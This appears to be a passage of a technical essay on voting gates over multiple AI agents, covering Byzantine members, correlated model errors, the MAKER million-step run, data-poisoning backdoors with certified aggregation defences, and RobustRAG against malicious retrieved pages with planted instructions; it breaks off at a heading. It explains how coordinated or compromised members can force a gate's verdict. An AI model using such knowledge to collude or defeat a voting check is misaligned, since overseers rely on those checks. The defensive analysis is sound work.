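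At q = 0.9 and k = 3, the gate fails once in 730 decisions and averages 3.7 votes. A simple majority of seven fails twice as often and averages 4.4 votes, even if it stops as soon as four members agree. For the 1,000-step task, a lead of five is enough. It averages 6.25 votes per step and fails about one-sixth as often as a majority of thirteen that stops early, which averages 7.8.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a 10% error rate and a target of a 95% chance of completing the whole task, a 1,000-step task requires a lead of five votes and a million-step task requires a lead of eight.

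Byzantine members lower q to (1 − b)p. At p = 0.9 and b = 0.2, q falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the lead k needed to keep the failure rate at 0.14% rises from three to seven. The average number of votes is roughly k/(2q − 1), so it rises from 3.7 to almost 16, and each decision costs about four times as much.

This calculation assumes that the gate draws a new member at random from a large pool for each vote, so each vote has the same chance b of being Byzantine. An operator might come close to this by sending each request to a randomly chosen model instance from a large set. The formula does not apply to a fixed panel. An honest member that is queried again may repeat its earlier mistake, and if the gate counts votes in order of arrival, Byzantine members can answer first. With k = 3, three fast Byzantine members would win before any other member voted. A fixed panel in which each member votes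 once therefore needs k to be at least f + 1, which matches the earlier rule that a safe lead must exceed f.

The rule also sets no limit on the number of votes. When q is close to one half, voting can continue for a long time, so a practical gate needs a cap, after which it abstains. If q is below one half, requiring a larger lead makes the gate more likely to release the wrong answer.

### A million steps without an error

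Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested this rule on a very long task in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Cognizant, whose laboratory built MAKER, reports in its summary *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that reasoning models of early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, had failed completely beyond about eight disks in a study by Apple.

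MAKER makes a separate call to a language model for each vote on each move. The model, OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini, is given the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy that determines the next move. It replies with the next move and the resulting position. The system samples replies until one is three votes ahead of any other, then passes that move and position to the next step. It discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that both were signs of faulty reasoning. About one in ten replies longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter replies.

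The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Each move needed at least three votes, so the run took more than 3.1 million calls to the model, and the first three rounds of voting accounted for nearly all of the cost. Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by estimating the cost of the whole run with each candidate, including the extra votes that a less accurate model needs. They estimated that gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered.

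The lead of three came from the formula. A three-vote lead gives at least a 95% chance of finishing a million steps without an error if the model errs on fewer than about 0.36% of its replies. A two-vote lead would require an error rate below 0.022%.

The design depended on voting on each move separately. If a model gets one move right with probability p, a reply that covers m moves is entirely right with probability p^m, so long replies rarely agree with each other. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the expected cost grows exponentially with m. Lyons and Vanderkulk found something similar in 1962 when they split a computer into modules and voted on each one.

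A perfect run is strong evidence of reliability, but it doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were three failures per million steps, a run of this length would still have about a 5% chance of being perfect. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) therefore describes the result as "zero observed errors".

A few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason. One of them, move 10,241, took 18 votes. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues printed for this move, the model misread the list of disks on a peg, mistaking the bottom disk for the top one. Those replies contained the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them as two separate answers. A gate that compared only the moves would have added their votes together, bringing the wrong answer closer to outvoting the right one.

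Meyerson and colleagues also counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If all moves had been equally hard, there should have been one or two at most. They found many more when they accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and fewer when they discarded such replies. Discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, so it helped mainly by removing mistakes that tended to occur together.

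The task also suited voting because each step had one right answer and a known method for finding it. Cognizant acknowledges that MAKER carries out a known plan. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents multiply five- or six-digit numbers, letting them break the problem down themselves and vote on how to do it. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and reached 95% on the six-digit ones.

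None of these runs included a malicious member. The formula shows how much one would have cost. The table assumes an honest error rate of one in a thousand, a million-step task and a 95% chance of finishing without an error, with every vote drawn afresh:

| Byzantine share of votes | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 5% | 6 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
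| 20% | 13 | 22 |
| 40% | 42 | 211 |

Even a 5% share of malicious votes more than doubles the number of votes needed. For a model this accurate, that number depends almost entirely on how many malicious votes the operator expects, and making the honest members more accurate would reduce it very little.

### The Six Sigma Agent and the 2f + 1 rule

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, make a similar proposal for business tasks such as checking invoices and routing customer complaints. They work at Lyzr, which sells AI agents, and took the name from a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million. Their system splits a task into small actions, has five instances of inexpensive models carry out each one, and groups outputs with similar meanings. If the largest group has less than 60% of the votes, the system adds four instances at a time, up to thirteen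 in total.

Patel and colleagues calculate that five models that each err 5% of the time produce a wrong majority in 0.12% of cases, which beats a single model with a 1% error rate. The calculation is correct if the errors are independent and all five members are honest. If one of the five is Byzantine, the binomial formula gives a wrong majority in 1.4% of cases, which is worse than the single model.

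The paper's headline result of 3.4 defects per million actions is weaker than it looks. It appears in a table of experimental results, but an appendix explains that the defect rates follow directly from the binomial formula. For thirteen votes and a 5% error rate, that formula gives about 1.0 defects per million, not 3.4. Establishing a rate of 3.4 per million by testing would have required roughly 880,000 consecutive defect-free actions.

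The figure also assumes that thirteen members vote on every action, but the system usually stops at five. Under the stated 60% rule, three matching wrong answers out of five are enough for release, which by the formula can happen up to 1,160 times per million. In the paper's case studies, however, the system requested more votes after splits of 3–2 and even 4–1, both of which the stated rule would have accepted.

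Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families, and they give a formula for the failure rate when errors are correlated. With that correlation and a 5% error rate, the formula gives a failure rate of about 0.4%, more than a thousand times their headline figure. They nevertheless conclude that the design tolerates a correlation of up to 0.99. This seems to be an algebra mistake, since solving their formula for thirteen votes gives a limit of about 0.00005.

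Patel and colleagues' argument for the size of the panel raises a different problem. They cite results from distributed computing showing that a system needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine ones, but only 2f + 1 to tolerate f crashes. They classify wrong answers as crash faults, because a model that errs is "incorrect but not adversarial", and conclude that 2f + 1 members are enough.

But a crashed member casts no vote, while a mistaken one votes for the wrong answer. If members could only give the right answer or stay silent, a trusted gate could release the first answer it received, and f + 1 members would be enough. Protocols such as Paxos, which Patel and colleagues cite, need 2f + 1 members to tolerate f crashes because they have no central counter. They decide by majority, and any two majorities share at least one member, which keeps decisions consistent.

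*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) uses the opposite label, calling an agent that follows the protocol but answers wrongly a "faulty Byzantine" agent because the other agents cannot distinguish its errors from deliberate manipulation. That label fits vote counting better. Separating honest errors from malicious ones is still useful for calculations, because an operator can measure the probability of honest errors, whereas malicious members can all choose to give the same wrong answer at the same moment.

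Patel and colleagues can use 2f + 1 members because their system sends all votes to a single counter. As with any trusted gate, that number is enough even if the f faulty members are malicious, provided the counter works. The last step of their counter is a language model that picks the best output from the largest group, and that model can make mistakes.

The rule also leaves no margin for mistakes by honest members when f members vote maliciously, which is why three Byzantine members out of seven led to the 34% failure rate in the first table.

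## Measuring the mistakes that models share

The failure rates so far assume that honest members err independently. Suppose instead that seven honest members all err together on 5% of questions, and that on the rest each errs independently about 5.3% of the time, so that each still errs on 10% of questions overall. A four-of-seven gate then fails about 5.0% of the time, compared with 0.27% if all errors were independent. Almost all of its failures come from the shared errors. Adding members of the same kind can't bring the rate below 5%, because they would err on the same questions.

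Raising K doesn't help either. If all seven reviewers overlook the same security hole, the change gets seven approvals and passes whether K is 4 or 7. A high K blocks a bad change only when fewer than K reviewers approve it.

### Correlation and the effective number of votes

The usual measure of shared mistakes is the pairwise error correlation r. For two members that each err with probability e, it is

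r = (P(both err) − e²) / (e(1 − e))

The value of r is 0 if two members' errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same questions. In the example, any two members err together on 5.3% of questions, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent, so r is 0.47.

Correlation makes the share of right votes swing more from question to question. For N members with accuracy p, the variance of that share is

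p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r) / N

Each of the N votes contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of votes contributes r times as much, and turning the total into a share divides everything by N². With independent votes the variance would be p(1 − p)/N. So N correlated votes average out error as well as

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones, and this is the effective number of votes. Nine votes at r = 0.4 count as about two. However many members the operator adds, the effective number stays below 1/r, which is 2.5 here.

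This figure describes variance and does not fix the probability of a wrong majority. In each of the following panels, seven members err 10% of the time:

| How the errors fall | r | Effective votes | Wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven err on 5% of questions, and independently on the rest | 0.47 | 1.8 | 5.0% |
| Each errs 53% of the time on 19% of questions, and never on the rest | 0.47 | 1.8 | 10.6% |
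| Exactly three, picked at random, err on 23% of questions | 0.26 | 2.7 | never |

The members of the first two panels have the same accuracy and the same correlation, but the second panel fails twice as often as the first, and slightly more often than a single member. An operator can use the effective number to notice that a panel is less varied than it looks, but has to find the gate's failure rate some other way.

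### Programs that failed together

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program from one specification, and a voter selects the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the technique to 1978. Algirdas Avizienis, its best-known advocate, hoped it might save money because each version would need less testing. That hope depended on independent programmers making different mistakes.

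Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. According to the engineer Ganssle's blog, each version then went through a million automated tests, and many failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence assumption at the 99% confidence level. Poor programming was not the reason, as Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, described the individual versions as extremely reliable.

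Supporters of N-version programming disputed how Knight and Leveson had run the experiment, and the two published a reply. They had confined their conclusion to the particular problem they set. They had also rejected only the assumption that versions fail independently, and voting can still help without it, because three versions with somewhat correlated failures can fail less often than one. Engineers went on arguing about whether the gain justified writing the extra versions. As late as 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk called fault correlation a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

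Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation in 1985 that requires no contact between the programmers. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let h be the probability that a newly written program fails on one particular input. Two independently written programs both fail on it with probability h². Over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is therefore the average of h², which equals the square of the average of h plus the variance of h. Joint failures are more common than independence predicts unless every input is equally hard. In terms of the correlation,

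r = Var(h) / (e(1 − e))

With two options, Condorcet's theorem applies to each question separately, so as a panel grows, its failure rate approaches the share of questions that a typical member gets wrong more often than right. That share is 5% for the first panel in the table and 19% for the second, so adding members to the second raises its failure rate.

This statistical model is exact for self-consistency, because samples from one AI model for the same prompt are independent, and h is that AI model's error rate on the question.

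### Evidence from language models

Models can share mistakes in two ways. They can fail on the same questions, which r measures, and they can also give the same wrong answer to those questions. The second matters for a gate over answers, because a wrong answer rarely gets K votes when the wrong votes are split among several answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same option when both are wrong. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on HuggingFace, a site for sharing models. Most questions had ten options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. Models from the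 same company agreed more often on both leaderboards. But agreement also rose with accuracy, even between models from different companies.

Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, each missed about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. An operator would have gained almost no variety by using both.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for measuring shared mistakes, because test writers deliberately make some wrong options tempting. Even so, models don't always choose the same wrong answer. On the 160 questions that all 37 models missed in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about a quarter to all of them.

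Shared mistakes also get through approval votes, because a reviewer that shares the proposer's mistake will approve the proposal. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they had one model at a time grade the others by comparing their answers with its own. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r directly. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the label chosen by most of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors (r) was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. In Kohli's simulation, a majority vote of independent judges with similar error patterns was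 about 94% accurate. The real majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and the best single model 71.8%. On three other tests, the panel scored 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points below its best member.

Kohli tried rewording the prompt, reordering the labels and adding randomness, but the effective number of votes stayed at about 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy or by its estimated error pattern closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one. A panel of five judges already had 1.96 effective votes on average.

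People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" are readings that a sizeable minority of annotators shared. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli's claim that shared difficulty explains just 6.8% of the accuracy gap is less convincing, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and a pair that people find easy may still be hard for every model.

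Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 305 four-option legal questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

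Some of these shared mistakes came from the test itself. Among the ten hardest questions, two concerned a government resolution that the prompt did not include, one depended on a court ruling too recent for the models' training data, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A wrong answer key also creates shared mistakes, because every competent model is marked wrong for the same correct answer. This may partly explain why more accurate models appear to have more correlated errors. The fewer real mistakes a model makes, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that come from faulty questions.

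However, a missing document is a real danger outside tests. If an operator gives every member the same incomplete file, they may all reason soundly and still reach the same wrong answer.

### A floor under the error rate

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derived how far voting can go when difficulty is shared. In their model, each member gets a hidden score on each question,

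√ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ

where U is the same for all members and stands for how easy the question is, and ξ is the member's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The member errs if its score falls below a threshold, which they set to match its error rate e. With two options and infinitely many equally accurate members, even the best possible way of combining the votes errs with probability

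Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For e = 0.1 and ρ = 0.55, the floor is 4.2%. It is again the share of questions that members get wrong more often than right.

The value 0.55 is the average that Turkmen and colleagues estimated for twelve models on medical questions. It is the correlation between the hidden scores, and the errors themselves are less correlated. For members that err half the time, ρ = 0.55 corresponds to an error correlation of r = 0.37. Turkmen and colleagues fitted their statistical model only to pairs of members, but its predictions of how many would fail at once closely matched the data.

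They also compared ways of choosing a panel. If errors were independent, the best five members would be the five most accurate models. When errors are correlated, it is better to add the model that contributes the most new information about the right answer, given the members already chosen. On the medical questions, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for a panel chosen by accuracy and about 16.9% for the best single model. A rule that put too much weight on avoiding overlap did worse than both panels because it brought in weak models.

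The better panel drew on four companies. In these data, models from the same company had hidden correlations of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different companies. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most correlated pairs in that panel each paired models from different companies. But the panel had only two same-company pairs, so it provides little evidence either way.

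### Where voting helped

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-consistency raised the average accuracy of small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) over four benchmarks from 48.6% for a single line of reasoning to 53.2% for a vote. Accuracy rose from 74.2% to 80.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only from 11.7% to 12.5% on much harder competition problems. This is probably because the models can usually solve the school problems, so a vote removes their occasional mistakes. On most of the competition problems, the model's most common answer is wrong, so a vote selects a wrong answer.

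Whether voting appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. Self-consistency is compared with a single sample from the same model, so no stronger member can be outvoted. The vote on Colombian law was compared with the best of 15 very unequal models. It beat their average accuracy of 0.746 by almost ten percentage points, and it beat eleven of the 15 individually. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help holds only for an operator who already knows which model is best. The vote is a reasonable choice for an operator who has no labelled questions to find that out.

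Using members of equal strength removes that problem, but their errors can still be correlated. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), three models judged from news articles whether events people had bet on had happened. (The thesis names one of the three as GPT-5 Nano in its text and GPT-4o in its tables.) The models scored between 81.2% and 82.4% on 1,189 questions. Their majority vote scored 82.9%, six more correct answers than the best model. Independent errors would have given about 91%. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, which made the three votes equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes.

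All three models read the same articles. In one case they had to say whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted an episode in a particular season of *Saturday Night Live*. None of the ten articles mentioned him, so all three wrongly answered no.

### How to measure a panel

The operator needs a test set of questions with known answers, as similar as possible to those the gate will handle. The labels should come from people or from direct checks, such as running the code. If a model supplies them, any mistakes that a member shares with that model will be marked correct. Kohli avoided a newer version of one benchmark because some of its labels came from models in the same families as the judges.

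Every member then answers every question on its own, and the operator records the answers themselves as well as whether they were right. The next step is to count how many questions no member got wrong, how many exactly one got wrong, and so on. For nine members with 90% accuracy, 1,000 questions would give roughly these counts:

| Members wrong | Independent errors | All nine err together on 5% of questions |
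|---|---|---|
| 0 | 387 | 584 |
| 1 | 387 | 292 |
| 2 | 172 | 65 |
| 3 | 45 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 to 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 50 |

If the nine members erred independently, all of them would be right on 39% of questions. A higher figure, such as 58%, is a warning that they share more mistakes than they would by chance. Each member still errs on 100 questions, so the same number of errors falls on fewer questions.

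Easy questions can also produce unanimity, which is less harmful. Suppose half the questions are trivial and members are independently right 80% of the time on the other half. All nine are right on 57% of questions, and the majority is wrong on only 1%. The operator therefore has to look at the bottom rows of the table, where most members are wrong.

The operator can also find the gate's failure rate from those rows without a formula, by counting, for each K, the questions on which at least K members approved a bad proposal or gave the same wrong answer. Counting only matching wrong answers can make a large difference. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 sentence pairs, but they gave the same wrong label on only 29.

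A code-review gate needs separate error counts for bad and good changes, because pooling them can create a correlation where there is none. The earlier reviewers miss 30% of bad changes and refuse 2% of good ones. Even if they err independently within each group, their pooled errors have a correlation of 0.15 in a test set with equal numbers of bad and good changes.

If members differ in accuracy, the comparison with independence should use each member's own error rate. Shuffling is a simple way to do this. Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, which preserves the number of errors but breaks any link between models. In 10,000 such shuffles, the correlation averaged 0.06 and never reached the observed 0.39.

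Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes settled after about 200 questions, but measuring rare joint failures takes far more data. Showing that the majority is wrong less than once in 10,000 questions takes about 30,000 questions without a wrong majority. Even a test of that size covers only mistakes that occur without an attacker, because an attacker can make several members fail together on a case that no test contains.

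### Reading dissent and unanimity

Once the gate is in use, the operator sees votes but no labels. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a panel of independent members will look divided. They count a vote as visibly split if each side has at least two votes. With N members of accuracy p, and q = 1 − p, the probability of a split is

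1 − p^(N − 1) · (Nq + p) − q^(N − 1) · (Np + q)

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one member is wrong and that at most one is right. Seven reviewers who are each 80% accurate split on 42% of questions, although their majority is right on 96.7%. Twenty members who are each 90% accurate split on 61% of questions, although their majority is almost certain to be right. Frequent splits are therefore normal in a panel with no faulty members.

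As N grows, both a correct majority and a visible split become nearly certain. The chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))^N, and the chance of a near-unanimous vote like p^N. The two rates are equal when 4q = p, which gives p = 0.8. At any accuracy below 0.8, but not at 0.8 or above, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This happens at 32 members for p = 0.75, at 14 for p = 0.7 and at six for p = 0.6.

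An accuracy below the 0.8 crossover is no reason to distrust the majority or to stop adding members, because a panel can be split and still be right. Sasahara and colleagues are concerned with people who see all the votes and may lose confidence in a sound answer. Their results come from theory and simulation, and how people react has yet to be tested.

The size of a majority's lead is a better guide to its reliability than whether any member dissented. If members are independent and equally accurate, a majority that leads by k votes is as reliable as a gate that stops once one answer leads by k. When each member is right with probability p = 0.7, an 8–6 majority is right 84% of the time, compared with 94% for all 14-member majorities. But the votes alone cannot show whether p is above one half, because members who are right 20% of the time split as often as members who are right 80% of the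 time.

When a panel splits less often than independent members would, after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy, it is a sign that the members share mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues call this a "dissent deficit". In the table of nine members, a panel with independent errors visibly splits on 22% of questions, compared with only 7% for the panel with shared mistakes.

Unanimity is much weaker evidence when panel members share mistakes. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Kota's three models agreed on 82% of questions, when independent errors would give 56%, and they were unanimously wrong on about 114 questions instead of the expected seven.

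Kota's panel was still more accurate when its members agreed, getting 88% of unanimous votes right but only 58% of split ones. Unanimous answers were right 97.9% of the time when the models' stated confidence was above the median, and 75.4% of the time otherwise. On split votes, stated confidence made almost no difference to accuracy.

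## Deciding what must be independent, and testing it

Testing on labelled questions measures how often honest members err together, but not how often an attacker will take over several of them at once. The bound f is therefore an assumption, only as good as the operator's reasons for thinking an attack on one member leaves the others honest.

Suppose that each of the seven members of a four-of-seven gate has a 2% chance of turning Byzantine. If they turn independently, the chance that four or more turn is about 5 in a million. If a tenth of each member's risk instead comes from events that turn all seven at once, each member still has a 2% chance of turning, but there is a 0.2% chance that a single event turns the whole panel. This makes four or more Byzantine members about 375 times as likely.

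Such an event is a common-cause compromise. Neither adding members nor raising K protects against it, or against a mistake that all members share. The 0.2% would remain even if the operator made every member immune to individual attacks.

### How many members one event can reach

Members with the same weights share whatever those weights contain. If someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, that input will trigger it in all seven instances. Members from different companies may still read the same poisoned document or work from the same altered prompt. They may also run under one account, so whoever controls the account controls all of them.

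One party can also hold several votes by running several services under different names, even if the gate checks that each vote comes from a different service. Finally, members that can communicate may coordinate, even if each was honest at the start.

The operator can count how many members each of these causes affects. No single cause should affect K members, enough to force a false pass, or N − K + 1 members, enough to force a false block. In a four-of-seven gate, both rules mean a single cause should affect at most three members.

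Spreading members over several providers helps only if it respects that limit. The following figures assume that each member has a 1.8% chance of turning on its own and that each provider has a 0.2% chance of an event that turns all its members:

| Providers | Chance that four or more of seven members turn |
|---|---|
| One | 2,000 in a million |
| Two, with four and three members | 2,140 in a million |
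| Three, with three, two and two members | 170 in a million |
| Seven, with one member each | 5 in a million |

Using two providers is slightly worse than using one. The gate still fails whenever the larger provider fails, and it can now also fail if the smaller provider fails and one of the larger provider's members fails independently. With three providers, most of the remaining risk comes from the provider with three members failing along with one other member.

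None of this helps if all seven members read the same poisoned document. The operator has to decide which threat matters most and replicate whatever it targets, so that an attacker who corrupts one copy gains only one vote.

### Separate training data

Someone who can add documents to a model's training data may be able to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They found that the number of malicious documents needed for an attack stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew. An operator who assumes a limit on how much of the training data an attacker controls should therefore state it as a number of documents rather than a percentage.

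*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee in those terms for classifiers, models that assign an input to one of several classes. Its method, DPA, computes a number from the content of each training sample and uses it to assign the sample to one of many separate parts. DPA trains one classifier on each part and takes a plurality vote. A sample's part depends only on the sample itself, so adding or removing one sample changes one part and at most one vote.

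As in the earlier 2f rule, a changed vote can narrow the winner's lead by two. For example, if 32 of 50 classifiers vote "cat" and 12 vote "dog", the lead is 20. An attacker who adds or removes up to ten images cannot change the result if ties go to "cat". If ties go to "dog", the limit is nine. Altering an image counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one image and adding another. A vote's certificate is the number of changes it provably withstands, which is at most half the number of classifiers.

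The proof requires that the same part always produces the same classifier. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the samples before training and fixed the random seeds.

DPA lowers accuracy because each classifier sees so little data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, so 50 classifiers get about 1,000 each. In Levine and Feizi's tests, such classifiers were 56% accurate on average, and their vote was 70% accurate. For half of the test images, the vote was right and certified against at least nine changes. With 250 classifiers, the vote's accuracy fell to 56% and the certificate for half the images fell to five changes, because the weaker classifiers disagreed more.

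Handwritten digits are much easier. Levine and Feizi split 60,000 of them among 3,000 classifiers, about 20 images each. A typical classifier was right only half the time, but the majority vote was right 93% of the time. For half the test images, the vote was certified to withstand at least 509 changes to the training set.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends DPA by using each sample in several classifiers according to a fixed pattern, which improves the certificates. Such gains may be limited. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, DPA is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when it uses the learning method that needs the least data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the guarantee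 also covers backdoors, as long as the attacker could not trigger them without poisoning the training data.

Fine-tuning a pretrained language model suits this approach because it needs few examples. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided 50,000 examples of agents calling software tools among 500 copies of a model with one billion parameters, so each copy trained on only 100. Their vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. To force a particular wrong call on the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, close to the maximum of 250. But running all 500 copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3.

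All 500 copies came from the same pretrained model, so the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning examples. A backdoor from pretraining would be in every copy.

The common origin probably also explains why the copies agreed so often. Similar copies share mistakes, which limits the accuracy of their vote, but their agreement also widens the winner's lead and so strengthens the certificate. A vote can therefore have a large certificate and still be wrong. DPA needs each poisoned example to reach only one member, but it does not need the members' predictions to be independent.

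The guarantees are much weaker for longer text, because changing one token affects all the tokens after it. Ghitu and Wicker also trained 20 copies on people's preferences between pairs of answers and had them vote on every token. With one poisoned example, they could guarantee only about the first six tokens of a response on average, and with nine poisoned examples, less than one token. The vote did better against a real attack than these guarantees suggest. When they poisoned 10% of the preference data, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model, but at most 6% of the time against the vote.

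The certificates are conservative partly because they assume that one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a classifier. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) relaxes this assumption for attacks on labels by using information about the networks' internals.

### Separate documents

Many systems search for relevant documents and put them in the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If seven members all read the same ten web pages, a malicious page among the ten reaches every member. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, instead gave each page its own vote. Their system, RobustRAG, uses one model but calls it separately for each page:

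1. It shows the model the question and one page, and lets it reply "I don't know" if the page is no help.
2. It extracts keywords from the remaining answers, counting each keyword at most once per answer.
3. It asks the model to answer the question from the most frequent keywords, without showing it any of the pages.

On multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a plurality vote. Under the earlier rule, this is safe if the honest pages' top answer leads by more than f, which here is the number of malicious pages.

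For short answers, Xiang and colleagues kept keywords that appeared in at least a fifth of the replies. When all ten pages yield an answer, a keyword must come from at least two of them, which follows the K = f + 1 rule and stops one malicious page from introducing a keyword by itself. But when only five pages yield an answer, one page is enough, so the filter keeps the malicious page's keywords.

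To certify an answer, Xiang and colleagues worked out which keywords an attacker could push over the threshold, generated the final answer for every combination of those keywords, and took the worst one. This requires clean pages and a known correct answer, so operators can use it to measure the system's robustness on a test set but not to check live questions.

The RobustRAG experiments tested each setup on 100 questions, with one malicious page in ten. On short-answer questions about recent news, the small model Mistral-7B was 71% accurate with RobustRAG and 69% accurate with ordinary RAG when there was no attack. For 38% of the questions, RobustRAG's answer was provably correct whatever the malicious page contained. When the malicious page contained planted instructions, ordinary RAG dropped to 5% accuracy, while RobustRAG scored 72%. The proven figure may be lower than 72% because the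 proof is cautious, or because there are stronger attacks that nobody has tried.

The quality of the same model's short biographies fell more. With no attack, their average score dropped from 78 to 65 out of 100, because a list of keywords leaves out much of what a page contains. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), co-written by three of RobustRAG's creators, found a larger loss of accuracy with RobustRAG. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, RobustRAG scored 71% on the news questions, compared with 77% for ordinary RAG, and its biographies scored 61 instead of 81. *PRA-RAG* (2026) also criticises how much computation RobustRAG needs.

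ReliabilityRAG also gets a separate answer from each page, but uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked pages, and gives the answering model the full text of those pages instead of keywords. Its biographies scored 80 without an attack and 78 when the top-ranked page was malicious.

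The guarantee is harder to rely on, however, because it depends on the model that detects contradictions. With ten pages, two of them malicious, Shen and colleagues' theorem requires that model to wrongly flag fewer than about 6% of pairs of honest answers as contradictory. With 50 pages, ten of them malicious, the limit is close to 1%. Xiang and colleagues also assumed that an attacker could manipulate search rankings, while Shen and colleagues relied on top positions being harder to corrupt.

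A model that sees one page at a time cannot combine facts from two pages, and Xiang and colleagues left questions that require this to future work. Separate pages may also have the same owner. An operator worried about this could group pages by owner and give each group one vote.

### The Hugging Face incident

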